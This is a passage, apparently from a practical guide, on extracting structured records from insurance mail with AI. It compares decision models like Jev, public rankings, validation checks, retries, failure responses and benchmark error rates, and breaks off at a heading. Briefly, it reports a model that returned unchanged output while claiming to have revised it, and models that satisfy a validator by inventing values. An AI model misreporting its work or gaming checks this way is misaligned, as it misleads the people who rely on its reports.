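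TypeSafe has not published Jev's weights or a model card, the usual summary of how a model works and performs, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026). In *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) tried to infer the design from 10,000 requests. According to Hume, Jev keeps the knowledge of a pretrained language model but reads probabilities directly from its internal state, as GLiDE does. Hume reconstructed this from outside the company, so GLiDE's internals are only a guide to how Jev may work.

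Jev's well-known speed and price figures come from TypeSafe itself. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Almeida says the company cannot prove that the price isn't subsidised. TypeSafe also claims that Jev is up to 193.6 times faster and 444.6 times cheaper than leading language models. According to the Japanese news report *ハルシネーション排除、最大200倍高速* (@IT, 2026), the comparison used the averaged answers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as its reference. It therefore measured quality as agreement with those two models, which may themselves have been wrong.

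Two outside sources give some support for the speed. The Hugging Face index described below recorded a median of 196 milliseconds for Jev. According to techtrenches.dev's *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*, a developer at the software company Vercel reported answers 5 to 18 times faster after replacing an OpenAI model in one safety check. The developer also claimed better accuracy, but Vercel did not publish the test.

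The price hardly matters to the insurer. If its messages average 1,000 tokens, Jev would process all 10,000 messages for 42 cents a month, excluding the questions. Ordinary models would cost $2 to $100 a month plus a charge for output, based on Almeida's range of $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens. A single claim paid in error could cost more than a year's savings. Speed and price matter more to a company that makes millions of decisions a day or needs each one in a fraction of a second.

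Other companies soon followed. Understanding AI lists Cloudflare, Amazon and OpenAI among those that built models of the same basic design. OpenAI's entry in the comparisons below is a decisions version of GPT-6 Luna. Smith (2026) reported in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* that Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 in October for routing, classification and similar tasks. Perplexity released its Decider models and training code that others may reuse. Google's Gemini Decision 1 was listed in one of the public rankings by mid-November.

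### Weaknesses that TypeSafe has published

TypeSafe documents several kinds of question that Jev handles badly. Botmonster Tech reports that the documentation rules out counting, comparing dates and arithmetic. According to techtrenches.dev, a page on version 1.13 adds questions that require linking several facts, and inputs padded with irrelevant material. The insurer can work around each of these:

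| Weakness | What the insurer can do |
|---|---|
| Counting | Have code count the attached invoices |
| Comparing dates | Have code check whether the incident falls within the policy period |
| Arithmetic | Have code add up the invoice amounts |
| Linking several facts | Ask about each fact separately and combine the answers in code |
| Irrelevant material | Remove legal footers and quoted copies of earlier emails |

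Removing material can also lose needed information, such as a policy number that appears in a quoted email but not in the customer's reply. Code should search the full message for such values before cutting anything.

TypeSafe AI recommends limiting each question to a judgement that a knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds. An independent test reported by techtrenches.dev supports this. An engineer using Jev to flag dangerous computer commands replaced a vague question with several narrow ones and combined the answers in code. False alarms fell from 14.5% to 1.8%. However, the engineer had assembled the 130 test commands by hand. The engineer also did not try the narrow questions on an ordinary language model, so the gain may have little to do with Jev.

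The Tom's Hardware article *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* adds that Jev may answer a question's literal wording instead of its meaning and that attackers can manipulate it. The insurer has reason to take manipulation seriously because it reads mail from strangers, some of whom would gain from a misclassified message.

Scanned letters are a further problem because Jev 1.14, a later version, accepts images only as an experimental feature with a warning label. In its release announcement, *Jev*, TypeSafe AI declines to vouch for such features in production. An insurer that receives letters on paper should therefore convert its scans to text with other software first, and check the conversion too.

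### How decision models compare

Two public rankings, both called the Decision Index, compare decision models. One is on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the other is from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Allahyar and colleagues, who work for GLiDE's maker, reported the results given here, but the rankings' maintainers did the scoring.

The Hugging Face index includes 37 public benchmarks, but since 20 October 2026 its ranking has depended only on hidden questions, which developers cannot train their models on. One hidden set, S, contains new questions of familiar types, and the other, O, covers subjects absent from the public benchmarks. The overall score is 0.6 × S + 0.4 × O, so GLiDE V1.2, with 68.31 on S and 76.32 on O, scored 71.5. Models must answer within a second, without written reasoning, on a specified graphics processor. Across 225 models,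 hidden scores were about 4 points lower than public ones, so results on public questions should be treated with some caution.

The first version of the Artificial Analysis index gave equal weight to four tests: factual knowledge, difficult exam questions, deciding when to use a software tool, and recognising unsafe content. Version 2, published on 8 November, adds two tests, one of decisions about documents and one of whether rewording a question changes the answer. It also raises private data's share of the score from 25% to 45%. Version 2.1 revised the rewording test a few days later.

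| Model | Maker | Hugging Face, 22 October | Artificial Analysis, version 1 | Artificial Analysis, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiDE V1.2 | Fastino | 71.5 | 65.0 | 72.5 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 68.0 | 56.2 | 69.8 |
| Jev 1.14 | TypeSafe | 60.2 | 57.1 | 66.2 |
| Gemini Decision 1 | Google | – | – | 66.0 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Microsoft | – | 53.8 | 62.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna (Decisions) | OpenAI | – | 48.5 | 60.3 |

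A dash means Allahyar and colleagues give no score. On 15 November, the three leading models on version 2.1 were Drex Max v1.1, SubQ Snap 1.2 and GLiDE V1.2, all from small companies and within 0.1 points of one another. The Hugging Face list had grown to 300 models by 12 November. A newer model, GLiDE 27B, scored 73.4, the second-highest score, and the much smaller GLiDE 9B scored 62.5, slightly above Jev.

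The scores depend heavily on the choice of tests. Decider v1.2 gained 13.6 points between versions 1 and 2.1 of the Artificial Analysis index and went from just below Jev to clearly above it, though neither model's version changed. A difference of a point or two is therefore weak evidence of which model would sort an insurer's mail better. The scores are also not percentages of correct answers. GLiDE V1.2 scored 71.5 on the Hugging Face index but answered 81.5% of one sample of that index's questions correctly. The insurer can use the indexes to pick three or four models to try on its own messages.

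### Whether a decision model can hallucinate

People usually say a language model hallucinates when it states something false or invented as if it were fact. Almeida claims that Jev "*can’t* hallucinate", which is true in a narrow sense. A softmax over the offered options gives no probability to anything else, so a decision model cannot invent a policy number, cite a clause that doesn't exist or return an answer that isn't on the list. Tom's Hardware accepts that the model does not make up statements and data, but notes that it can still misclassify.

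Constrained decoding also restricts an ordinary model to the permitted answers, apart from the few exceptions that providers document. A decision model adds speed and a probability for every option.

Neither method prevents the model from choosing a wrong answer from the list. GLiDE V1.2 answered 81.5% of the Hugging Face sample correctly, and the remaining 18.5% were wrong answers from the permitted list. On the same index, 2.65% of Jev's answers were wrong even though Jev gave them a probability of at least 95%. In Munot's experiments, Jev chose an option from every list that contained no right answer, which is even closer to hallucination in the ordinary sense.

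The injury field shows why the distinction is not very reassuring. Suppose the burst-pipe customer mentions no injury and the model returns "yes". A model without restricted answers might have written "The customer was hurt when the pipe burst." Neither answer has any basis in her letter, and a claims handler who trusts either one will open an injury claim. The "yes" may even be harder to catch, because it has no details that could seem odd to the handler.

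### The insurer's choice for each output

No single method suits the whole record.

| Output | Method |
|---|---|
| Department, injury, currency, complaint about service | A decision model, or an ordinary model with constrained decoding |
| Policy number, invoice number, amount claimed | Code lists the candidates in the message, and a model picks one or "not stated" |
| Date of the incident | Constrained decoding, which permits a calendar date or "not stated" |
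| Sender's name | Constrained decoding, which permits any text in the field |
| Draft reply | A prompt |

Dates need extra care, because customers write "last Tuesday" as often as they write the date. If the model can only answer with a calendar date, it has to work out the date itself, and a wrong answer will still look like a valid date. The insurer could add a field for the model to copy the customer's own words. Code can then work out the date from those words and the date of the letter, and compare it with the model's answer.

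A decision model can't draft the reply, so the insurer needs an ordinary model anyway. It could use that model for every field and avoid paying for, testing and monitoring a second one. A decision model is worth adding only if it makes fewer errors on the insurer's own mail or gives probabilities that better separate right answers from wrong ones.

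## Validating the output and handling failures

After the model fills in a record, the insurer's software can run five checks to determine whether to act on it, but each check misses some errors.

| Check | What it catches | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | A record that breaks off halfway | "Plumbing" as the department |
| Schema | "Plumbing", or a policy number with seven digits | An incident dated after the letter |
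| Rules within the record | An incident dated after the letter | An incident date that is wrong by a day |
| Lookup in outside records | A policy number that the insurer never issued | The policy number of the customer's husband |
| Permission to act | A refusal that no claims handler has signed | A signed refusal that misreads the policy |

The order matters because each check relies on earlier ones. A program cannot compare two dates until it has read them and confirmed that both are dates. The first checks also use the fewest resources, while a lookup needs another system and checking permission may take a person's time.

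Programmers wrote rules that compare fields within a record long before they used language models. OWASP's *C5* (2018), a guideline from a software-security organisation, gives the example of a start date that must come before an end date. The insurer's rules can also use values that code has copied from the message, such as the date of the letter.

The schema check is still necessary when the provider uses constrained decoding. Anthropic's constrained decoding does not enforce numeric ranges or text length limits. Its programming tools move these limits into the field descriptions, and some then check the response against the original schema. If the amount claimed must be above zero, the model could still return −1,240, and only a validator would stop it. Anthropic also advises developers to ignore capitalization when comparing listed values, so that "Home Claims" is not rejected for its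 capital letters.

### Wrong orders that match the schema

In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) measured how many errors get past a schema. The test, OrderBench, has 300 invented restaurant orders, 30 for each of ten situations, all with known right answers. The menu has seven items, with sizes, permitted changes, allergens and dietary labels. The model had to accept each order, ask for clarification or reject it for safety, and record the items and any allergies or dietary needs. Li gave every order to four open models twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it, making 2,400 calls in total.

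These are the results with the schema enforced:

| Model | Matches the schema | Exactly right | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B-fast | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

An acceptance is unsafe if the order conflicts with an allergy or diet, or includes something the restaurant does not offer. Gemma unsafely accepted 125 of the 300 orders. All of these errors came from five of the ten situations, in which it wrongly accepted 125 of 150 orders.

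An order counts as "exactly right" only if every item, size, quantity, change, allergy and dietary need matches. GPT-OSS correctly chose whether to accept, query or reject 98.7% of orders, so most of its errors were in the details. Some of these errors would matter little in a kitchen, but others would lead it to serve the wrong food.

GPT-OSS was exactly right 83.0% of the time with the prompt alone, and enforcing the schema made no clear difference to that rate. Enforcement helped Llama more, raising the share of its outputs that matched the schema from 68.7% to 100% and reducing its unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%.

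Li used one prompt, a tiny menu and models well below the current frontier, and warns against treating the rates as estimates for a real restaurant. The kinds of error are more useful to a designer, because they show which checks to build. Li gives five examples:

| Order | What the model accepted | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A classic burger with pineapple | Pineapple, which the menu doesn't offer on burgers | A menu lookup |
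| Satay noodles, from a customer allergic to peanuts | The noodles | An allergen rule |
| Fries with cheese sauce, from a customer who wants no dairy | The fries with the sauce | An allergen rule |
| A vegan option: a classic burger with extra cheese | The burger with the cheese | A dietary rule |
| Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado | Avocado on both | The customer's words |

The menu lookup needs only the items, but the allergen rule also needs the allergy, which the model enters in the record. If the model leaves out the peanut allergy, the noodles pass the check. Li found that 4.7% of outputs recorded allergens incorrectly with the schema enforced. Code can reduce this risk by also searching the customer's message for words such as "allergic" and "peanut". This will sometimes flag a customer who writes that she has no allergies, but the only harm is an unnecessary question.

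No rule about menus or allergens can catch the avocado error, because another customer might well want two bowls with avocado. The restaurant has to compare the recorded order with what this customer asked for. The simplest way is to show her the order and ask her to confirm it.

Suppose one of the insurer's customers encloses an invoice for €900 and claims all of it except a €100 call-out fee, which her landlord has paid. If the AI gives the amount as €900, it matches the invoice total and passes every rule, but the correct amount is €800. The insurer could state the amount in its acknowledgement and ask her to correct it if it is wrong.

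### Why records fail on form

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, studied outputs that fail the first two checks. The study covered 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models to produce a record. Verma put the schema in the prompt, without constrained decoding, and checked each output with Pydantic, a widely used Python validator. When a record failed, the software returned the error to the model and allowed up to three more attempts.

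Of the 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28.2%) failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of those failures. Without it, the failure rate was 9.3%, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 3.5% of the time.

| Visible failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Code fence around the record | 60.5% |
| Text too long | 23.4% |
| Value does not match its pattern | 11.2% |
| A copy of the schema instead of a record | 3.4% |
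| Other | 1.6% |

A code fence is a pair of marks that makes a chat window display the text between them as code. Removing the fences made only 48.0% of the 681 fenced records valid. Most of the others also contained text that was too long.

These hidden errors used up retries. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts had a fence, and the error message showed only that the software could not read the record. Haiku stopped adding fences by the third attempt, but 24 records still ran out of attempts because of a field that had been too long since the first attempt. Verma recommends removing the fence before validating, so that the first error message covers the remaining faults. The study did not test whether this reduces retries.

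Later attempts fixed 679 of the 704 records that failed at first. Of the 25 that never passed, 24 came from Haiku. The other came from GPT-4o mini, which broke a rule about identifiers that the prompt had not stated, and still failed after the error messages stated it.

Sometimes the schema needs changing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 18 failures because it exceeded length limits. Eight of these were notes of 251 to 315 characters, where the limit was 250. Verma rechecked the stored outputs against higher limits, and all 18 passed. Before the insurer limits its letters to 300 words, it should find out how long its good letters are.

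Verma measured only whether records had the right form. The 679 repaired records may contain any number of wrong values.

### Constrained decoding compared with validation and retries

Constrained decoding prevents many of these failures, but only when the provider's software supports the schema. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick) compared constrained decoding with validating unrestricted output and retrying, using 9,558 schemas from real software. Retrying with the validation errors returned to the model produced valid output for 95% of the schemas, while some popular implementations of constrained decoding did so for only about 50%.

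| Model | Provider's restricted output | Unrestricted, first attempt | Unrestricted, up to five retries with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 50.2% | 86% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 91% | 98% |

Most of the advantage appeared before any retry. Lee and colleagues attribute the low figures for constrained decoding partly to rules the method cannot express, such as a field that is required only when another has a certain value. Some software also lacks support for features the method could handle. Validation has no such limit because it runs after the model has finished. It typically added one to three seconds per schema.

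Lee and colleagues counted schemas, many of them complicated, and gave each the same weight, so these figures do not mean that half of all restricted outputs are invalid. An insurer that writes its own schema can keep to the features its provider supports. Anthropic's service rejects a schema with unsupported features, so a developer will usually discover the problem in testing. The insurer can then use constrained decoding for the basic form and a validator for rules the provider can't enforce.

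### What retries can fix

Suppose 2.5% of the insurer's records fail on form, and every new attempt has the same chance of failing whatever happened before. The probability that three attempts all fail is

0.025 × 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.0000156, or about 0.0016%.

With 10,000 messages a month, 250 would fail the first attempt, about six would also fail the second, and roughly one every six months would fail the third as well. Retries would add less than 3% to the number of requests.

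In practice, failures are often not independent, because every attempt uses the same message and schema. Suppose 50 of the 250 failures come from messages with medical files too long for the model to process, and the other 200 are due to chance. The 50 fail every time. If chance failures occur 2% of the time, four of the 200 fail twice and almost none fail three times. After three attempts, about 50 records are still missing, roughly 320 times the number predicted by the first calculation.

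The insurer can detect this by comparing the failure rates of first and second attempts. In this example, the rate rises from 2.5% to about 22%. When that happens, the insurer should find out what the repeated failures have in common instead of allowing more retries.

The schema study shows the same pattern. GPT-5 nano failed on 14% of schemas at the first attempt and still failed on about 6% after six attempts. If the attempts had been independent, less than 0.001% would have remained.

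In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) examined published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. One system solved 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts that stay in the conversation and lead the model to repeat its errors, so developers should clear them before each retry.

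That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Yang calculated the success rate of later attempts from the 81.2% itself, so the close match between the theory and the result does not test the theory. A second system started afresh each time and still solved only 49.5% of problems within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. Some problems are too hard for a given model even when the conversation is cleared.

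Whether to show the model its error is also unsettled. Lee and colleagues found almost no difference between plain retries and retries with error messages on most groups of schemas, but on the hardest group the messages raised success by about six percentage points. *Failing to Explore* (2026), which tested models on search tasks, reports that plain retries worked better because models often repeated an invalid query after seeing the error. The insurer could make one plain retry, then one with the error message, and record which works.

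No number of retries helps with an output that is valid but wrong, because nothing has failed. Suppose each attempt has a 92.5% chance of giving a right answer, a 5% chance of giving a valid but wrong one and a 2.5% chance of failing validation. For 10,000 messages, the results are:

| | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,250 | 9,487 |
| Valid but wrong | 500 | 513 |
| No valid record | 250 | 0.16 |

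Retries add 237 right answers and 13 wrong ones, and the share of wrong answers among valid records stays at 5.1%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the general result that with more retries, fewer tasks run out of attempts, but making accepted answers more accurate requires a different way of generating or checking them.

### Refusals, truncated output and service errors

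Some failures have little to do with the record, so software should check why the model stopped before it reads the text. Providers return this reason as a code with each response.

A program that checks only the status code can mistake a refusal for an ordinary answer, because Anthropic returns both with the same code. It also charges for refusals. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let software detect refusals. A letter that describes an assault might cause a refusal, and the same model may well refuse again. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* recommends trying another model.

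The schema can also cause refusals. Anthropic says a field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may trigger one, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. This affects any schema that puts a reasoning field before the answer to improve accuracy.

Output is truncated when it stops at a length limit. A truncated record usually fails to parse, but a truncated draft reply may be harder to catch. The schema permits any text in the reply, so if the software requests the letter separately as plain text, a letter that breaks off before stating the customer's deadline will pass every check on form. The software can detect the truncation from the stop code, and retrying with a higher limit may fix it. When a message and its attachments fill all the space the model has, the insurer has to split or shorten them.

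Service errors are failures of the provider or the connection. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reports from its customers' data that about 5% of requests to AI models fail in production, and that capacity limits cause nearly 60% of those failures. Three attempts within a second may all hit the same shortage, so the software should wait longer after each failure. It should also give every message a unique number so that a repeated request cannot open a second claim.

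### The danger of automatic repair

Removing a code fence or correcting "Home Claims" to "Home claims" is a safe repair because it cannot change the meaning. A repair is risky when it could produce several different records that would all pass the check.

In the satay noodles example, the allergen rule rejects the order if the model records the peanut allergy correctly. A repair program designed only to satisfy the validator could delete either the noodles or the allergy, since both changes make the record pass. If it deletes the allergy, the wrong order passes every check and the kitchen prepares the noodles for a customer who is allergic to peanuts.

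*RepairFormer* (Paul, King and Shokri, 2026) describes a milder form of this problem in programs that repair damaged files. Existing methods often restore a valid structure by deleting content, which can change what the file means. Repairing a truncated record carries the same risk. If the output stops in the middle of invoice number 20417, a program that adds the missing punctuation may save the number as 204.

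Asking a model to make the repair is still risky. If the software reports that the incident date is later than the letter's date, the model can satisfy the rule by returning any earlier date, even one that doesn't appear in the letter. Passing a rule is therefore weaker evidence that the output is correct after the model has seen the error message.

A model asked to repair a record may also return it unchanged. *ReadingMachine* (2026), a system for summarising large collections of documents, asked a model to revise groups of themes that had failed a check. The model sometimes returned the same groups with a statement that it had revised them. Software should therefore run the full set of checks on every record after a repair attempt and ignore the model's account of what it changed.

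*ContractRL* (2026) describes a more cautious method for repairing the instructions that a model sends to other software. The model proposes small edits, such as replacing one value, and a validator checks each edit against the current record and the schema. If an edit is invalid, the software does not carry out the instruction, and the model uses up one of a limited number of attempts. The validator limits the damage from malformed edits, but it can still accept an edit that is valid and wrong.

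For fields that affect safety, Li advises asking the customer instead of repairing the record. The same applies to fields that identify people. If a customer leaves one digit out of her policy number, she could have meant any of up to 73 numbers. When an insurer issues numbers in sequence, several of these may belong to other customers, and choosing the closest match could send her claim to a stranger. Asking her avoids guessing, though it may take a day.

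### Choosing a response to each failure

The insurer can decide in advance what its software should do when a check fails. The software can escalate, which means passing the case to a person instead of acting on the model's output. It can also fail closed, which means taking no action when a check fails or cannot run.

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The provider's service is unavailable | Wait and send the same request again |
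| The output reached its length limit | Retry once with a higher limit |
| The model refused | Try another model once, then escalate |
| The record does not match the schema | Remove any code fence, validate again, and retry up to twice |
| The department is still missing | Use a default: a general inbox that a clerk reads |
| The incident is dated after the letter | Escalate to a clerk |
| The policy number is not in the database | Ask the customer |
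| The injury field is still missing | Escalate to a claims handler |
| The customer database is unavailable | Fail closed: hold the message until the lookup works |
| No claims handler has approved a refusal | Fail closed: do not send the letter |

A default is safe only if it does little harm when it is wrong. Sending a message to the general inbox causes some delay. Entering "no" when the model hasn't answered the injury question could leave an injured person's claim unopened, and nobody would know the answer was missing. For the question about complaints, "yes" is the safer default because a mistake only sends the complaints team an unnecessary copy.

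Failing closed prevents wrong actions but can also delay correct ones. If the customer database is down for a day, about 450 messages will be waiting, some of them from people with a flooded kitchen or a hospital bill. The insurer needs to assign someone to watch that queue and set a time limit after which a clerk handles each message by hand.

Li also recommends storing each model output with the results of its checks. The insurer can then rerun the checks after changing a rule, as Verma did with the length limits, and see which old records would pass or fail before the new rule affects any customer.

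## How often valid outputs are wrong

In published tests, the share of wrong answers ranges from almost none to more than 70%, depending on the task, the source material and how strictly the researchers compared answers. No published rate will match the error rate on an insurer's own mail, but the tests show which outputs are likely to need the most checking.

### Text, scanned pages and meetings

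Singh and colleagues published the Structured Output Benchmark in April 2026. It has 5,000 records based on encyclopaedia passages, 209 based on scanned pages and 115 based on meetings. The researchers converted the scanned pages to text beforehand and used existing transcripts of the meetings, so every model received plain text. The results therefore do not measure errors in reading images or recognising speech.

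These are the results for the model with the most correct values on each kind of source:

| Source | Best model | Outputs that match the schema | Values exactly right | Records entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Scanned pages | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | Under 1% |

The averages give more weight to complicated schemas. In one valid but wrong answer, a model returned "25 to 35" as the target market for a new product, though the participants in the meeting had said 15 to 35 years old.

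Because invalid outputs score zero, both invalid records and wrong values in valid records lower the figures in the fourth column. Dividing the fourth column by the third gives the accuracy within valid records, which is about 85% for GLM-4.7 on text and 28% for Gemini on meetings. The distinction matters most for GPT-OSS-20B, which came last on text with 69.3% of values right. Only 85.8% of its outputs matched the schema, but about 81% of the values in those outputs were right. Validation and retries might therefore bring it close to the leaders.

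The models' rankings also changed with the type of source. GPT-5.4 came third on text and ninth on scanned pages, while Gemma-4-31B came eleventh on text and first on scanned pages. An insurer that receives both emails and scanned letters should test a model on each separately.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether enforcing the schema makes the values more accurate. They gave three models the 115 meeting transcripts twice, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with the provider also enforcing it. The last column below again divides the correct values by the share of valid outputs.

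| Model | Match the schema | Values right | Values right within valid records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

With enforcement, the two Gemini models produced more valid records, but accuracy within those records barely changed. GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid records, but only by about seven transcripts. None of the three showed the loss of accuracy that Ray found in much smaller models, but with so few transcripts and such low scores, the test could easily miss a modest loss.

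The benchmark's scoring makes the models look worse than they might in use. A model that returns "USA" gets no credit if the reference is "United States". The order of a list also counts, so a model that lists Ciro Ippolito before Hal Ashby is marked wrong on both names and both nationalities. When the researchers gave partial credit for shared words, GLM-4.7's score on text rose from 83.0% to 88.4%, and Gemini's score on meetings nearly doubled to 46.4%. Differences in wording may therefore explain much of the low score on meetings.

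The researchers also switched off reasoning where the provider allowed it, and newer models are now available. On the other hand, a real system would have to transcribe the meetings itself, which would add errors.

JigsawStack, the company behind the benchmark, also makes one of the 21 models, Interfaze-Beta, which came fifth on text with 82.1% of values right. This calls for some caution, but the main finding doesn't depend on Interfaze-Beta, since every model had far more valid records than entirely correct ones.

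### How field errors add up

An insurer usually acts on a whole record, so it needs to know how often every field is right. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) measures both field and record accuracy. To test their own confidence scores, Goh and Mueller corrected two public datasets, on financial news and personal data, and created two more, on insurance claims and data tables. Both researchers work for Cleanlab, which makes software for detecting errors in AI outputs. Cleanlab benefits if such errors appear common, although it has published the data for others to check.

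Each cell gives the percentage of fields that were right, followed by the percentage of records with every field right.

| Dataset | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news, 7 fields | 92.2 / 58.0 | 94.9 / 70.0 | 91.9 / 55.7 | 88.7 / 42.2 | 93.5 / 62.4 |
| Personal data, 56 fields | 96.6 / 26.0 | 97.9 / 46.0 | 97.3 / 33.0 | 97.2 / 30.0 | 97.9 / 44.0 |
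| Insurance claims, 4 fields | 75.0 / 33.3 | 76.7 / 30.0 | 75.8 / 30.0 | 77.5 / 40.0 | 77.5 / 30.0 |
| Data tables, 7 fields | 86.3 / 45.0 | 95.6 / 76.0 | 82.9 / 28.0 | 94.4 / 72.0 | 96.4 / 77.0 |

Suppose each of n fields is right with probability a, and an error in one field makes an error in another no more or less likely. The probability that the whole record is right is then aⁿ. For GPT-5 on financial news, that gives

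0.949⁷ = 0.693, or about 69%.

The observed figure was 70.0%. The formula comes within 1.5 percentage points for the other four models on this dataset too.

That match does not prove that the errors are independent, because an average can hide large differences between fields. If six fields are right 99% of the time and the seventh 70%, the average is also about 94.9%, but with independent errors only 66% of records would be entirely right (0.99⁶ × 0.70 ≈ 0.66). Errors that tend to occur in the same records could raise that figure back to 69%.

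The formula's predictions are clearly too low for personal data. GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right, so the formula predicts that about 30% of its records (0.979⁵⁶) would be entirely right, but 46% were. Across all five models, the actual share was 10 to 16 percentage points higher than predicted.

At an error rate of 2.1%, 100 records with 56 fields each contain about 118 wrong values. If the errors were independent, they would affect about 70 records. GPT-5's errors affected only 54, an average of 2.2 wrong values per faulty record, so they must cluster in some records.

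It is unsurprising that errors cluster, because a single misreading can make two fields wrong. If a model enters an exam date as a date of birth, it leaves the date field empty and puts a false value in the birth field. Some texts are also more confusing than others. One message says that a "sex education seminar has been moved NE Northeast". GPT-4.1 mini recorded "sex" as a person's sex and "NE Northeast" as the direction, where the reference has only "Northeast".

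The 97.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the 56 fields are empty in a typical record. One sample document, a receipt for a course fee, contains only an amount, a currency code, a company name and a credit card number. A program that left every field blank would get 52 of the 56 fields right for this receipt, or 93%. The insurer should report accuracy separately for fields that have a value in the message and fields that don't.

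In the insurance claims, by contrast, each of the four fields is a group of details, and one wrong detail makes the whole group wrong. This partly explains why only 75–77.5% of fields were right. In one claim, a shop owner calls to report that a customer slipped on a wet floor. GPT-4.1 mini copied the claim number, date and police report number correctly, but it also listed an insured object numbered "OBJ-000001", which the caller never mentioned. The percentages all fit a set of only 30 claims, where each claim would count for 3.3 points, so the differences between the models on this dataset mean little.

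Suppose 95% of the insurer's 70,000 monthly field values are right, which leaves 3,500 wrong ones. The number of faulty records then depends on how the errors cluster:

| How the errors fall | Messages with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same message | 3,500 |
| Independently | About 3,020 |
| Always all seven fields together | 500 |

If errors are independent, each field must be right 99.3% of the time for 95% of records to be entirely right, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. The insurer can't calculate which of these cases applies, so it has to count faulty records as well as faulty fields. It should also count the errors in each field separately, because a wrong policy number does harm that a misspelt sender's name may not.

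### Wrong choices from a list

Errors can't accumulate across fields in a single choice, but the error rate can still be high. These independent tests of Jev cover four kinds of decision. The contract and network results come from Tang and Zheng's review of 28 early studies of decision models. The result on judging AI answers comes from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), and the one on probability comes from *General Decision Models* (2026).

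| Decision | Jev was right | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it | 77.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 83.2% |
| Which of two AI answers is better, or whether an answer is factual | 88.3% | Best open decision model, 89.0% |
| Which outcome is most likely after new evidence | 67% | Language models that reason first, 82–100% |
| What a request to a network asks for, with every field right | 98.1–99.1% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 99.5–100% |

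The averages combine collections of very different difficulty. On RewardBench, one of the collections of AI answers in the second row, Jev was right 92.5% of the time, 1.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On JudgeBench, which is harder, Jev's accuracy fell to 78.6% and the gap widened to 14.6 points.

Makers' own tests can also produce better results than outside tests. Allahyar and colleagues report that GLiDE V1.2 got 97.0% of clinical decisions right in their own test, compared with 81.5% of decisions in the outside sample described earlier. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap does not show that the clinical figure is wrong, but it does show that an insurer can learn little from one accuracy figure about accuracy on its own mail.

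The near-perfect results on network requests may be due more to an easy test than to the models' accuracy. Tang and Zheng warn that claims of equal performance often come from tests on which nearly every strong model gets nearly everything right. In another study they reviewed, Jev and two language models all passed 63 of 63 checks. A model with a true error rate of 4.6% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 63 (0.954⁶³ ≈ 0.05), so the insurer could not use such a test to rule out 460 misdirected letters among 10,000.

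Classifying messages by topic can be much harder. Accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' bank enquiries was 66.5%. In a study of coding agents that Tang and Zheng reviewed, the labels for routing tasks matched the researchers' own labels in 63–82% of about 109 cases.

Researchers who label content often report F1 instead of accuracy, because accuracy can be misleading when a label is rare. If 1% of letters report an injury, a program that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time but finds no injuries. F1 combines two measures:

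F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of letters marked "yes" that actually report an injury, and recall is the share of injury letters that the program marks "yes". A program that always answers "no" has a recall of zero.

Rafe and Das had models label details in accounts of road crashes. According to Tang and Zheng, Jev's F1 was 0.908, compared with 0.967 for Claude Fable 5.1. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev on 15 social-science labelling tasks, and it trailed the best language model on 14 of them, by a median of 11.6 points. The comparison is demanding because they chose the best of 19 models separately for each task. *Jev-ToM* (2026) notes that Deußer and colleagues, across 37 other datasets, found strong results on many tasks but weaker ones for some sets of labels.

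Jev cannot reason in writing before it answers, which may explain part of the gap on contracts and probability. This limitation would matter more for deciding whether a policy covers a ruined floor than for choosing which department should receive a letter, since most letter writers state their purpose plainly.

### How often people agree

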